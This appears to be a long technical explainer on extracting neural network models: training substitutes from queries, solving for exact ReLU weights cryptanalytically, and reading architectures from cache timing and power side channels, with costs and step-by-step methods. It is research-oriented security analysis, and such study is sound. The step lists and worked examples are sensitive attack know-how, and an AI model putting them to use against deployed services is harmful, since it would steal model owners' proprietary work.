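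At the start of the attack, the searched settings gave better agreement than the target's own, probably because the target's settings suited about 54,000 training images and the attacker had 100. After 102,400 queries, all the substitutes agreed with the target about equally well. An attacker who wants to copy behaviour therefore has little use for stolen training hyperparameters of the kind Wang and Gong recover.

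The search also produced substitutes whose adversarial images fooled the target more often. Juuti and colleagues traced the late part of that advantage to dropout, which they had added to the searched version, so tuning doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Adversarial images are also the main reason to care about the target's architecture. Juuti and colleagues built five digit classifiers with one to five layers and attacked each of them with substitutes of all five designs, ten times per pairing. On ordinary digits, substitutes at least as complex as the target almost always agreed with it at least as often as substitutes of the same design did, while simpler ones did much worse. For adversarial images, 19 of the 20 mismatched pairings did worse than the matching design, by less than 1% in two cases but by far more in others. Images crafted on a three-layer substitute fooled the three-layer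 target 78.4% of the time, compared with about 12% for images crafted on a one-layer substitute.

Papernot and colleagues, however, found that the type, number and size of the substitute's layers had relatively little effect on such attacks. Oh and colleagues' results for larger photograph classifiers fall in between, since inferring the target's family improved their attacks by only 3.5 percentage points. The pairings in *PRADA* include some extreme mismatches, and all the networks were trained from scratch on a single simple task. An attacker who plans to craft adversarial images has some reason to infer the architecture first, but the size of the benefit varies.

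The best queries for agreement can even differ from the best queries for making adversarial images. For traffic signs, Juuti and colleagues got the highest agreement (62.5%) by randomly shifting the colours of their starting images. Adversarial images made with that substitute caused the target to give a chosen wrong answer 27.5% of the time. Moving each image towards a randomly chosen class produced a substitute with only 47.6% agreement, but its adversarial images worked 84.8% of the time.

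### The two routes compared

The earlier figures for digit classifiers allow a direct comparison with brute force. The table assumes both attackers send the 102,400 queries that Juuti and colleagues used. It prices compute at $3 per GPU-hour and each query at $0.001, which is roughly what Amazon charged for image recognition in 2023, according to Oliynyk and colleagues.

| | Brute force over architectures | Brute force including training settings and data | Substitute with tuned settings |
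|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate designs trained | 288 | 18,144 | 1 |
| Queries | 102,400 | 102,400 | 102,400 |
| Computing time | 24 hours | 63 days | 26 minutes |
| Cost of computing | $72 | $4,500 | $1.30 |
| Cost of queries | $102 | $102 | $102 |
| What the attacker ends up with | Many designs that fit about equally well, each with a working copy | The same, with many more candidates | One working copy with 96% agreement, and no knowledge of the original design |

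The figures come from separate experiments on similar networks, so only the large differences mean much. Brute force repeats the substitute attack once for each candidate design, and the first run already produces a working copy. The other 287 runs are useful only for identifying the original design, which they may fail to do.

For a network this small, repeating the attack 288 times less than doubles the total cost, because the queries cost more than the computing. For a larger target such as VGG-16, a full search requires 5.4 trillion training runs, while a substitute requires one, plus a few more to tune it. Yan and colleagues assume that each run costs $144.

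A cheaper version of the attack skips the synthetic images. With 50 real examples of each digit, or 500 queries in total, Juuti and colleagues' substitute reached 93% agreement with the target model. The queries would cost 50 cents.

### Finding suitable images

Those 500 digits were easy to obtain. An attacker without relevant images has to use unrelated photographs or synthetic images, and both have drawbacks.

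Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the Knockoff Nets attack with 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, which is varied enough to cover many tasks reasonably well. When they used retina scans instead, their substitutes for the other four targets were only 3.9% to 41.9% accurate. Even with ImageNet, the CIFAR-10 target rarely classified a photograph as "deer" or "horse", and the substitute was less accurate than the target on those classes, by 11 and 17 points respectively.

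In *Black-Box Ripper*, Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020) measured how the variety of query images affects a substitute's accuracy. They ran Knockoff Nets against a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 82.5% accurate, using photographs of other kinds of object. The substitute reached 74.5% accuracy with 90 kinds of object, 65.7% with 40, 46.6% with 10 and 36.4% with 6.

Their own method makes better images out of the same poor material. They first train an image generator on the unrelated photographs. The generator turns a list of numbers into a picture, and an evolutionary search adjusts the numbers:

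1. Generate a population of pictures and send them to the target.
2. Keep those to which the target gives the highest score for a chosen class.
3. Copy their lists of numbers, add random noise to the copies and generate new pictures.
4. Repeat until the target is nearly certain about one of the pictures, then use it for training.

This raised the substitute's accuracy from 36.4% to 69.9% with only six kinds of object to start from. However, every picture in every round is a query, and Bărbălău and colleagues deliberately set no limit on the number of queries.

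Data-free attacks, which use no real images, often need a great many queries. Most of those that Oliynyk and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 used between 1 million and 30 million. The most accurate label-only attack took 8 million queries to reach 87.93% accuracy, and the same method took 20 million to reach 94.02% with full scores. At $0.001 per query, these attacks would cost $8,000 and $20,000, though services usually charge less per query at high volumes. Another team estimated that its attack would cost $360,000 on Amazon's service.

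Oliynyk and colleagues used far fewer queries. They generated pictures of each class with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The prompt "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour, so they listed about 30 kinds, from cassowary to nuthatch. They also used *active learning*, in which the attacker trains the substitute on a first batch, then queries the target with a varied selection of the unlabelled images that are hardest for the substitute to classify. With 10,000 queries, active learning raised fidelity from 73.40% to 78.55% when the target was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. With 1,000 queries it helped less, and against SimpleNet it made the result slightly worse, probably because the first batch was too small to train a substitute that could identify the hard images.

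This attack is only loosely "data-free". The attacker collects no photographs, but Stable Diffusion and the ImageNet-trained substitute had both already been trained on huge numbers of them. The attacker also has to know what the target's classes mean to write the prompts. The query counts are somewhat low too, because they cover only the training images. Oliynyk and colleagues tuned their attacks on 5,000 further images, and checking fidelity on those takes another 5,000 queries, five times a training budget of 1,000.

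Relevant unlabelled images can reduce the number of queries much further. Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images without labels. The attacker queried the target on 250 of them, received full scores, and trained a substitute with MixMatch, a technique that also trains the network on its own guesses for the remaining images. The substitute was 87.98% accurate, compared with 53.35% for ordinary training on the same 250 answers. With 4,000 answers, it reached 93.29%, compared with 95.75% for the target.

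### Harder targets

Commercial classifiers are usually more complicated than those trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and tiny images. Atli and colleagues studied the extraction of complex networks in a paper subtitled "Real Threat or Boogeyman?" They attacked five classifiers, all built on a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. In further runs, they compared a target that returned all its scores with one that returned only labels.

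| Task | Classes | Target's accuracy | Substitute, first test | Substitute, full scores | Substitute, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 256 | 74.6% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2% | 70.9% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 53.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 71.1% | 53.6% |

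In the first test, the substitutes kept between 75% and 97% of their target's accuracy, which broadly confirms the original results. But with 200 classes or more, losing the scores made the substitutes much less accurate, because a single label gives little information about how an irrelevant photograph resembles each of 200 bird species. Atli and colleagues describe the loss on the other three tasks as low or zero, although they report a fall of 17.5 points for CIFAR-10.

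They also expected attacks on commercial services to suffer because the services return only the ten or twenty most likely classes. Jagielski and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since their substitutes were about as accurate when the target returned five of its 1,000 scores as when it returned all of them.

Atli and colleagues' attack did much worse against targets trained from scratch. Its substitute reached 54.5% accuracy against a traffic-sign classifier with 91.5% accuracy, and 61.4% against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 84.5%. Using VGG-16 as the substitute instead of ResNet-34 made little difference. The earlier targets seem to have been easier to copy because both they and the substitutes were pretrained on ImageNet.

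Training the target from scratch is not much of a defence, though. Using 45,000 original images, Oliynyk and colleagues' ImageNet-pretrained substitutes copied such targets with a fidelity above 91%. Atli and colleagues probably did so much worse because they queried their targets with unrelated photographs. When Oliynyk and colleagues instead trained a substitute from scratch on generated images, it copied a ResNet-34 trained from scratch better (68.34%) than one pretrained on ImageNet (51.01%). They advise attackers to train the substitute in the same way as the target.

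Jagielski and colleagues attacked the largest target in these studies, a network with 193 million parameters trained on a billion Instagram images. Its top-five accuracy on ImageNet, the share of photographs whose true class was among its five likeliest answers, was 97.2%. They sent it 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and trained a 200-layer network on the answers. This substitute reached 94.26%, while the same network trained on ImageNet's own public labels reached 93.70%. The attack succeeded by their standard, because the network learned more from the target's answers than from the public labels. But it closed only about a sixth of the gap between the network trained on public labels and the target, so the substitute missed most of the benefit of the billion private images.

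Atli and colleagues nevertheless conclude, without testing it, that the threat is real. They argue that an attacker who knows the task can collect relevant images from search engines, public datasets or data vendors, and that the attacker's queries will then look like any customer's. Oliynyk and colleagues' CINIC-10 results support the conclusion for ten classes, with 89.64% fidelity from labels alone. Neither study tests relevant images on a target that has hundreds of classes and returns only labels, which is where the attack with unrelated photographs did worst.

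### Why the copy is never perfect

Even in the best conditions, a substitute disagrees with its target on some images, and it is far more likely to do so where the target is wrong than where it is right. Fidelity splits into two parts:

fidelity = *a* · *r* + (1 − *a*) · *m*,

where *a* is the target's accuracy, *r* is the share of its correct answers that the substitute reproduces and *m* is the share of its mistakes that the substitute reproduces. Oliynyk and colleagues measured all three for substitutes with the target's own architecture and 45,000 original images.

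| Target | Target's accuracy (*a*) | Correct answers reproduced (*r*) | Mistakes reproduced (*m*) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 94.83% | 43.57% | 90.61% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 98.44% | 21.13% | 93.50% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet first | 97.14% | 98.18% | 51.40% | 96.84% |

In the second row, the substitute reproduced 98% of the target's correct answers but only 21% of its mistakes. Picking one of the nine wrong labels at random would reproduce 11% of the mistakes. This substitute was the only one trained differently from its target, because it was first trained on ImageNet. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that this is why it reproduced so few mistakes.

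A more accurate target is more attractive to steal and also easier to copy faithfully, because it makes fewer mistakes. With the second row's values of *r* and *m*, each extra point of accuracy adds about 0.8 points of fidelity.

Oliynyk and colleagues go further and say that the target's accuracy limits fidelity. That holds in the table above, but fidelity can slightly exceed the target's accuracy. Their ResNet-34 substitute agreed with SimpleNet on 91.95% of the test images, while SimpleNet's accuracy was 91.76%. Jagielski and colleagues' substitute for a house-number classifier reached 97.61% fidelity to a target that was 97.36% accurate.

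A network's mistakes are hard to reproduce because they depend partly on chance. Jagielski and colleagues' clothing classifiers agreed on 93.4% of the test images when they had different starting weights and saw the training data in different orders. Agreement was no higher when they shared the starting weights (93.1%) or the data order (93.2%), so stealing the random seed for one of these would not have helped an attacker. The disagreements were concentrated among images that were unusual for their class.

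Jagielski and colleagues also cite a proof that the number of examples needed to learn a faithful copy of a deep network with random weights can grow exponentially with the network's depth. The proof covers any learning method that uses only noisy averages over the data, including the gradient descent used to train nearly all neural networks. Trained networks are far more orderly than random ones, as the fidelities above 90% show, so the result mainly shows that no general guarantee is possible.

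A few percent of disagreement between the substitute and the target matters mainly to an attacker who wants to find the target's weaknesses. In Oliynyk and colleagues' tests, at most 16% of the adversarial images crafted on a substitute also fooled the target. They attribute this to their crafting method, which changes each image as little as possible, so a small difference between the two models' decision boundaries is enough to make the attack fail. To remove such differences entirely, an attacker has to calculate the weights from individual, precisely chosen queries instead of learning from averages.

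## Solving for the exact weights mathematically

An attacker can calculate a ReLU network's weights because the network is piecewise linear. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so each neuron is either off or on. As long as no neuron switches, the network only multiplies and adds, and its output changes at a constant rate as the input moves along a straight line. When a neuron switches, that rate changes abruptly. The input at which this happens is a *critical point*, and the size of the change depends on the neuron's weights.

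*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) built on earlier attacks on shallow networks by treating the network as a cipher and its weights as the key. Like neural networks, many ciphers alternate linear and non-linear steps, and cryptographers have long attacked them by comparing the outputs for slightly different inputs. Cipher designers try to defeat this technique, but neural networks have no built-in protection against it.

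### One neuron in numbers

Take a network with two inputs and a single neuron:

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 · max(0, 2*x* − 4*y* + 2) + 1.

The attacker knows the form of this equation but none of its five numbers. The attacker first looks for a critical point. With *y* fixed at 1, the output is flat near *x* = 0, where it equals 1. At *x* = 3, it equals 13 and rises by 6 per unit of *x*. If there is only one bend in between, it must be where these two lines meet, at *x* = 1. A query at (1, 1) returns 1, as predicted, so this is the critical point. Any other answer would mean more than one bend, and the attacker would split the interval and search each half.

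The attacker then takes small steps forward and back from (1, 1) and calculates

bend = *f*(forward) + *f*(back) − 2 · *f*(1, 1).

| Step | Output forward | Output back | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* by 0.1 | 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| *y* by 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Both by 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0.6 |

The bend for *y* is twice the bend for *x*, so the weight on *y* is twice as large in magnitude. If the two weights had the same sign, the bend for the combined step would be 1.8. It is 0.6, so the weights have opposite signs, and their ratio is 1 to −2. The neuron's input is zero at the critical point, which gives an offset of 1.

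The attacker has now recovered *x* − 2*y* + 1, exactly half of the true expression. The missing factor of two doesn't matter, because doubling the output weight from 3 to 6 makes up for it.

However, a neuron computing −*x* + 2*y* − 1 would produce the same bends, but it would be on where the real one is off. In this tiny network, the attacker can tell the two apart because the output is flat on the side where the neuron is off. In a larger network, other neurons affect the slope on both sides. If those neurons added 4 per unit of *x* and 7 per unit of *y*, the slopes would be 10 and −5 on one side and 4 and 7 on the other. The attacker couldn't tell from these slopes which side has the neuron switched on.

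### One layer at a time

For a network with several layers, the attack has four steps:

1. Search along random lines for critical points, which can come from neurons in any layer.
2. Calculate weights at each point as if it belonged to the first layer. Points from the same first-layer neuron give matching results, while points from deeper neurons usually give results that match nothing, so the attacker discards them.
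3. Work out the sign of each neuron.
4. Use the recovered weights to calculate the first layer's output for any input, then attack the second layer in the same way.

Deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker can't set their inputs directly. At a typical critical point, about half the neurons in the previous layer are off, and the attacker can't learn anything about the weights leading out of those neurons. The attacker therefore has to combine partial results from several critical points. Errors also grow from layer to layer. In the attack by Carlini and colleagues, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. Carlini and colleagues therefore added a step that doubles the number of correct bits in the layers recovered so far.

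Their largest target had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and a single output. They recovered its 100,480 weights in under an hour, using about 3 million (2^21.5) queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than 2⁻²⁵, about 0.00000003. A smaller network with 210 weights took 65,536 (2¹⁶) queries, although 210 64-bit weights have 2¹³⁴⁴⁰ possible combinations.

### How a search over 2²⁵⁶ possibilities disappeared

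Carlini and colleagues could find signs efficiently only in networks whose layers narrow enough from input to output. For other networks, they had to try every combination of signs in a layer. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, or about 10⁷⁷. At a billion combinations per second, trying them all would take about 4 × 10⁶⁰ years.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) introduced a way to determine each sign separately. Its main method, the "neuron wiggle", starts at one of a neuron's critical points and nudges the input in the direction that affects that neuron most, then in the opposite direction. ReLU stops the change from reaching later layers on the side where the neuron is off, so the output should change more on the side where it is on. Other neurons also react and can mislead a single test, so the method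 combines results from 200 critical points.

Researchers tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and about 1.2 million weights. Finding all the signs would take an estimated 30 minutes on a 256-core computer, based on roughly four minutes per neuron and one core for each neuron in a layer. A single core would need about five and a half days, still a tiny fraction of the time an exhaustive search would take.

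There are 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations of signs, but that number measures the difficulty only if an attacker has to guess all the signs at once. A combination lock has the same weakness if each dial clicks at the right digit. A large number of possibilities, such as Yan and colleagues' 5.4 trillion designs for VGG-16, therefore doesn't prove that a secret is safe. Oh and colleagues' metamodel similarly reduces the search for digit classifiers, though less reliably.

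The 30 minutes covers only the signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already recovered everything else about the weights with the 2020 method. According to *Navigating the Deep*, that method fails in practice beyond the third hidden layer of most networks. The paper cites tests from *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. Even with all the earlier layers known, 36 hours of computing recovered only six neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth. The 2023 experiment was therefore not a complete extraction of a 1.2-million-weight network. Schneier on Security's *Model Extraction from Neural Networks* described the result as "much more theoretical than practical".

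### Reaching deeper layers

*Navigating the Deep* identifies two reasons why the older method stalled. It sometimes had too few independent equations to determine a neuron's weights, and it sometimes misattributed neurons in deeper layers to the layer under attack. After correcting both problems, the researchers used queries alone to extract networks with eight hidden layers, though each layer had only eight neurons.

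For the CIFAR-10 version, the attack took about 930 million queries and less than 20 hours on a desktop processor. It recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output. However, at least one of the missing weights affects the output for about 27% of the input space, so the 99.9% figure overstates how good the copy is.

An attacker could find some of the missing weights with more queries, but not all. If one neuron is always off at the critical points where a neuron in the next layer switches on or off, the attacker can't use those points to find the weight between the two neurons, even if both are on for other inputs.

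The same attack failed on a network with 16 neurons per layer. It recovered only 12 neurons in the seventh layer, too imprecisely to find their signs, and could not continue. The researchers consider rounding error the main obstacle to complete attacks on deeper networks.

### When the service returns only a label

The bends in the example are invisible if the service returns only "dog" or "car". Chen and colleagues published the first attack of this kind that works from labels alone, but its cost is about

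*n* × 2^(*n*² + *n* + *k*)

for *n* neurons in *k* layers. Four neurons in two layers require about 17 million steps, and ten neurons require about 5 × 10³⁴. They tested it on networks with at most four neurons.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab et al., 2024) instead uses the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. The boundary is flat as long as no neuron switches and usually bends where one does. The attacker finds a point on it by repeatedly halving the distance between an input labelled "dog" and one labelled "car", then follows the boundary until it bends. Each bend is a critical point, and the boundary's angles on either side give equations for the neuron's weights.

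A 2024 paper reports recovering all 935,370 weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. But according to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), the test of the step that recovers each neuron's sign used information a real attacker would not have. The program calculated the decision boundary's angles from the network's own weights and looked inside the network to see when neurons switched on or off. A later version of the 2024 paper includes an attack that uses only labels, but its target is an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons and specially constructed weights.

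In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), the same three researchers had already questioned whether the cost is polynomial. The attack needs critical points for every neuron, but some neurons almost never switch. In 20-layer networks trained on images of digits and clothing, the chance of seeing a switch in the neuron that switched least in each layer fell exponentially with depth. The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off because it has no effect on the output, but leaving out one that is always on spoils the recovery of later layers.

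Ito and colleagues found a way to handle neurons that are always on. Such a neuron never blocks its signal, so its weights merge with those of the next layer. The attacker can work out their combined effect from critical points in that layer.

Their 2026 attack also has a test for signs that needs no further queries. A neuron affects the angle of the decision boundary only on the side of a bend where the neuron is active, so the attacker can find its sign by comparing the two angles already measured there. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons each, the test found 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers when given accurate data about the bends.

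Ito and colleagues used these methods for what they describe as the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks. Their four targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on at least 98.4% of random-noise test inputs. However, the attack skips neurons that noise almost never switches on, and real images of digits or clothes might switch them on more often.

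### Polynomial cost and affordable cost

An attack is polynomial if the work it requires grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Doubling the size might then multiply the work by eight, whereas in an exhaustive search over signs, every additional neuron in a layer doubles the work. But a polynomial attack can still require far too much work to be practical. The table lists the cost of three attacks, again at $0.001 per query.

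| Attack | Hidden layers | Weights | Answers | Queries | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 1 of 128 neurons | 100,480 | Exact numbers | 3 million | $3,000 |
| *Navigating the Deep*, CIFAR-10 | 8 of 8 neurons | 25,178 | Exact numbers | 930 million | $930,000 |
| Ito and colleagues, digits | 4 of 16 neurons | 13,546 | Labels | 5.3 billion | $5.3 million |
| Ito and colleagues, digits | 6 of 16 neurons | 14,090 | Labels | 106 billion | $106 million |

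The cost depends much more on depth and the type of answer than on the number of weights. The network in the last row has only 4% more weights than the one above it, but the attack needs 20 times as many queries because Ito and colleagues collected 20 times as many bends for the deeper network. At 1,000 queries per second, that attack would take more than three years. Few thieves would pay millions of dollars for exact weights when a substitute like Juuti and colleagues' needs only 50 cents' worth of queries.

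Computing time could also become a problem. Canales-Martínez and colleagues calculate that the neuron wiggle's running time grows with the cube of the number of inputs. VGG-16 takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so it has 49 times as many inputs as a network that takes CIFAR-10 images. With cubic growth, four minutes per neuron would become most of a year. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since their measured times rose only from 37 to 114 seconds as the number of inputs grew from 256 to 3,072.

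### Why commercial models are still out of reach

All the attacks in the table assume the target calculates with high precision, typically 64-bit arithmetic. Many commercial models use 16-bit numbers, which have only about three significant digits. In a large network, the attacker also has to take tiny steps to avoid switching other neurons. In the one-neuron example, steps of 0.0001 should produce bends of 0.0006 for *x* and 0.0012 for *y*. If the service rounded its output to 16 bits, both would come out as about 0.001, and the attacker would conclude that the two weights were the same size. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) gives this reliance on high precision as one reason these attacks do not work on its larger, 16-bit image classifiers.

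Returning less precise answers only partly protects a model. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) notes that rounding the outputs disrupts the original attack, but that other attacks exist for services that return only labels. Those attacks get their precision by adjusting the input very finely, so they still need a target that accepts such inputs and processes them accurately.

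The attacker must also be free to choose any input. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1993 proof that, given only a fixed list of inputs and outputs, it is NP-complete to decide whether even a three-neuron network could have produced them. *Navigating the Deep* lets each input value range from −1,000 to 1,000 in tiny steps. An ordinary image file allows only 256 levels per colour channel, and text can't be varied in small steps at all.

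Most of the attacks have targeted fully connected ReLU networks, but researchers are extending them to other kinds of network. A convolutional layer is mathematically a fully connected layer with many repeated or zero weights, so much of the method carries over. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) cites several attacks on convolutional networks, including some on networks with max-pooling and one that uses only labels. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers PReLU, a variant of ReLU that lets part of each negative value through.

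Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a fixed fraction, whereas ReLU sets them to zero. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of a Leaky ReLU network and none in the ReLU version. They had access to the target's internal values and weights, so this was not a black-box attack.

Smooth activation functions, common in language models, have no sharp bends to find. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks a type of block used in many language models, but only in isolation, and a customer cannot query such a block directly. Attacks on complete language models have recovered the output layer at most. The largest network discussed here has 1.2 million weights, and Meta's largest Llama 3 has more than 300,000 times as many.

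The attacks in the table also require knowing the network's architecture, including the number of layers and the width of each, so anyone using them on a private network would have to find this out first. In principle, the network's outputs may contain this information too. The mathematician Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the complete outputs of a network with smooth sigmoid neurons determine its architecture and weights, apart from trivial rearrangements. But the proof requires the output for every possible input and gives no practical way to calculate the design. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker does not know.

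## Reading the architecture from hardware leaks

The exact methods require a known architecture, which an attacker may be able to get from the machine that runs the network. A *side channel* is a by-product of a computation that reveals something about it, such as its running time, memory use or power draw. Duddu and colleagues used one, response time, to estimate a network's depth. Attackers who can observe the machine more closely can learn much more.

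### Why a computation reveals its shape

Software usually carries out a convolutional layer as a multiplication of two large matrices. One of them holds the weights, with one row per filter. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a weight matrix with 64 rows and 576 columns, in a layer whose input has 64 channels. The layer must have 64 filters, and

filter width = √(576 / 64) = 3 pixels.

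The other matrix holds the input, and its number of columns gives the size of the layer's output. In a fully connected layer, the matrix sizes give the number of neurons. An attacker who learns the size of every multiplication therefore knows most of the architecture.

Larger multiplications also take more time and energy. For one image, a convolutional layer needs

multiplications = input channels × filter width² × filters × output height × output width.

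In the CoCalc digit classifier, the first convolutional layer requires 194,688 multiplications and the second requires 2,230,272, about 11 times as many. Doubling the number of filters in the second layer would double the number of multiplications in that layer.

The amount of computation needed to run a network depends on its architecture and hardly at all on the values of its weights, so side channels reveal the architecture much more readily than the weights. They reveal nothing about training hyperparameters such as the learning rate.

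### Sixteen candidates or 5.7 quadrillion

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Large matrices don't fit, so mathematical libraries cut them into blocks of a fixed size and multiply them block by block. Another program on the same processor can't read the network's data, but it can detect which parts of the library the network has just used by timing its own memory accesses. Yan and colleagues used these timings to count the blocks and estimate the size of each matrix.

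For small matrices, the measurement gives only a range, which the attacker narrows using the rules of network design. In one layer of ResNet-50, the measurements put the number of weights per filter between 68 and 384, and the number of input channels at 118. The weights per filter must equal the channels times a square number, and 118 is the only such value in the range, so the filters are 1 pixel wide. Yan and colleagues also assume that the number of filters is a multiple of 64, so they round 118 to 128, the true value. The same rounding would give 128 for a layer with 100 filters, so the method works best on conventional designs.

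They tested two libraries, the open-source OpenBLAS and Intel's MKL, with two kinds of measurement. The clearer measurement works only if the attacker and victim share a single copy of the library in memory, which most cloud providers prevent. The noisier one needs only a shared cache. The costs below use the earlier price of $144 per candidate.

| Library and measurement | VGG-16 candidates | Training bill | ResNet-50 candidates | Training bill |
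|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBLAS, either measurement | 16 | $2,304 | 512 | $73,728 |
| MKL, clearer measurement | 64 | $9,216 | 6,144 | $884,736 |
| MKL, noisier measurement | 1,936 | $278,784 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ | $820 quadrillion |

The last cost is about a thousand times that of trying every VGG-16 design in the original grid. MKL is harder to attack because it handles small matrices with a simpler routine, which reveals only the largest dimension and the product of the other two. The noisier measurement could not track that routine at all. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from one of ResNet-50's four modules, where the matrices are small. The other three together have only 41,472 possible versions, so the fourth must have about 137 billion.

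An attacker who narrows the search to 16 candidates still can't rely on accuracy to pick the right one. But each candidate is identical or very similar to the target, so someone who only wants a good design could train any of them for $144.

The result for VGG-16 is less impressive compared with educated guessing, since an attacker who knew the number of layers and assumed the usual conventions would have had only 56 designs to try. The side channel does reveal the number of layers, which Yan and colleagues assumed was known in their original count. The side channel would also be more useful against an unpublished design, but both of their targets were famous networks.

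The tests ran on one four-core Dell workstation. The attacker and victim were programs running under the same operating system, without the separation a cloud provider puts between customers. The network used a single processor thread.

### Recovering an unpublished design

Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020), in *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time*, attacked two unusual designs without assuming the attacker knew which family the designs came from. They were ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image classifier found by neural architecture search, and the part of the malware detector MalConv that prepares program files for analysis.

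The attack records the order of the operations and how long each one takes. A program then lists every wiring that could produce this order and discards those whose layer sizes do not fit the timings. MalConv had 20 possible wirings, and ProxylessNAS-CPU had 180,224. In both cases only one remained, and it matched the target exactly.

Design conventions helped here too. In one layer, the attack counted 143 matrix multiplications, roughly one per channel. Designers usually choose even numbers, so the number of channels was probably 142 or 144, and it turned out to be 144.

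The attacker needs a virtual machine on the victim's physical computer, memory shared with the victim, and the same version of the machine-learning software the victim uses. For ProxylessNAS-CPU, the attacker also has to know the search space the victim used, including the layer types and maximum block size. This assumption would not hold for a company that invented a new type of layer.

Hong and colleagues compare the 12 CPU-hours their reconstruction took with 40,000 GPU-hours for a search from scratch. They explain in a footnote that the second figure is for NASNet. The search for ProxylessNAS itself reportedly took 200 GPU-hours, or $600 at $3 an hour, because it started from an existing network. Guided search is now so cheap that a thief may save little by stealing a design of this kind.

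### Power readings

Modern processors report their own energy use to software. In *DeepTheft*, Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) recorded these reports 1,000 times a second while a network classified images. They then trained metamodels, much as Oh and colleagues did, but with power readings as input instead of the network's answers. One metamodel divides the recording into layers, and seven others estimate settings such as filter width. They estimated the number of filters from the amount of work in each layer and rounded the estimate to the nearest power of two.

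The researchers trained the metamodels on 50,000 recordings of 10,000 architectures, then tested them on 1,152 others with up to 152 layers. One recording per target was enough to predict its layers. The accuracy figures below are based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted sequence of layers into the true one.

| Conditions | Accuracy of the layer sequence |
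|---|---|
| Same processor, no competing work | 99.75% |
| Web server running on the same machine | 94.77% |
| Heavy artificial load on the same machine | 46.71% |
| Different processor | 59.83% |
| Different processor, after retraining on 100 architectures | 97.55% |

These results show that the attack depends heavily on the attacker's knowledge of the victim's hardware. Retraining fixes the problem with little effort, but only if the attacker can find out which processor the victim uses and get one like it. Repeating the query also helps against noise. With three recordings of each target, accuracy rose to 96.91% while the web server was running alongside the victim.

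The example networks probably also took little compute to make. A layer takes about the same time and power whatever its weights are, so the attacker, unlike Oh and colleagues, doesn't have to train the examples first. In a version of the attack that reads the processor's clock frequency, collecting all the recordings took two weeks on one workstation.

The main obstacle is access to the power readings. Gao and colleagues read them from inside a Docker container, which isolates programs on a shared machine. They reported the problem to Docker, which planned to release a fix in September 2023. Six of the 12 types of Amazon cloud machine that they list also exposed the readings. On one of these, they recorded a known network, and the trace looked like the one from their own workstation. They did not recover another customer's network there.

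### Chips and devices in the attacker's hands

Some attacks require a probe on or near the chip. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay attacked NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator for running neural networks on small devices. They used an oscilloscope to measure the chip's power draw while it ran LeNet, a small digit classifier. Their metamodels identified the number of filters running in parallel and the filter width in all 100 test recordings, the type of pooling in 95% and the pooling size in 99%.

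The recordings covered only LeNet's first convolutional and pooling layers, and the accelerator was a reduced version on a circuit board made for side-channel research. Gupta and colleagues did not try to recover the weights. *Mercury* (2023) describes a remote attack on the same accelerator. The attack recovers the sequence of operations with an error rate of at most 1%.

Researchers have since attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip sold commercially. NC State reports that electromagnetic measurements of the chip revealed the type and settings of every layer of the model running on it. The attack builds its reference measurements as it goes, so it also works on models the attacker has never seen.

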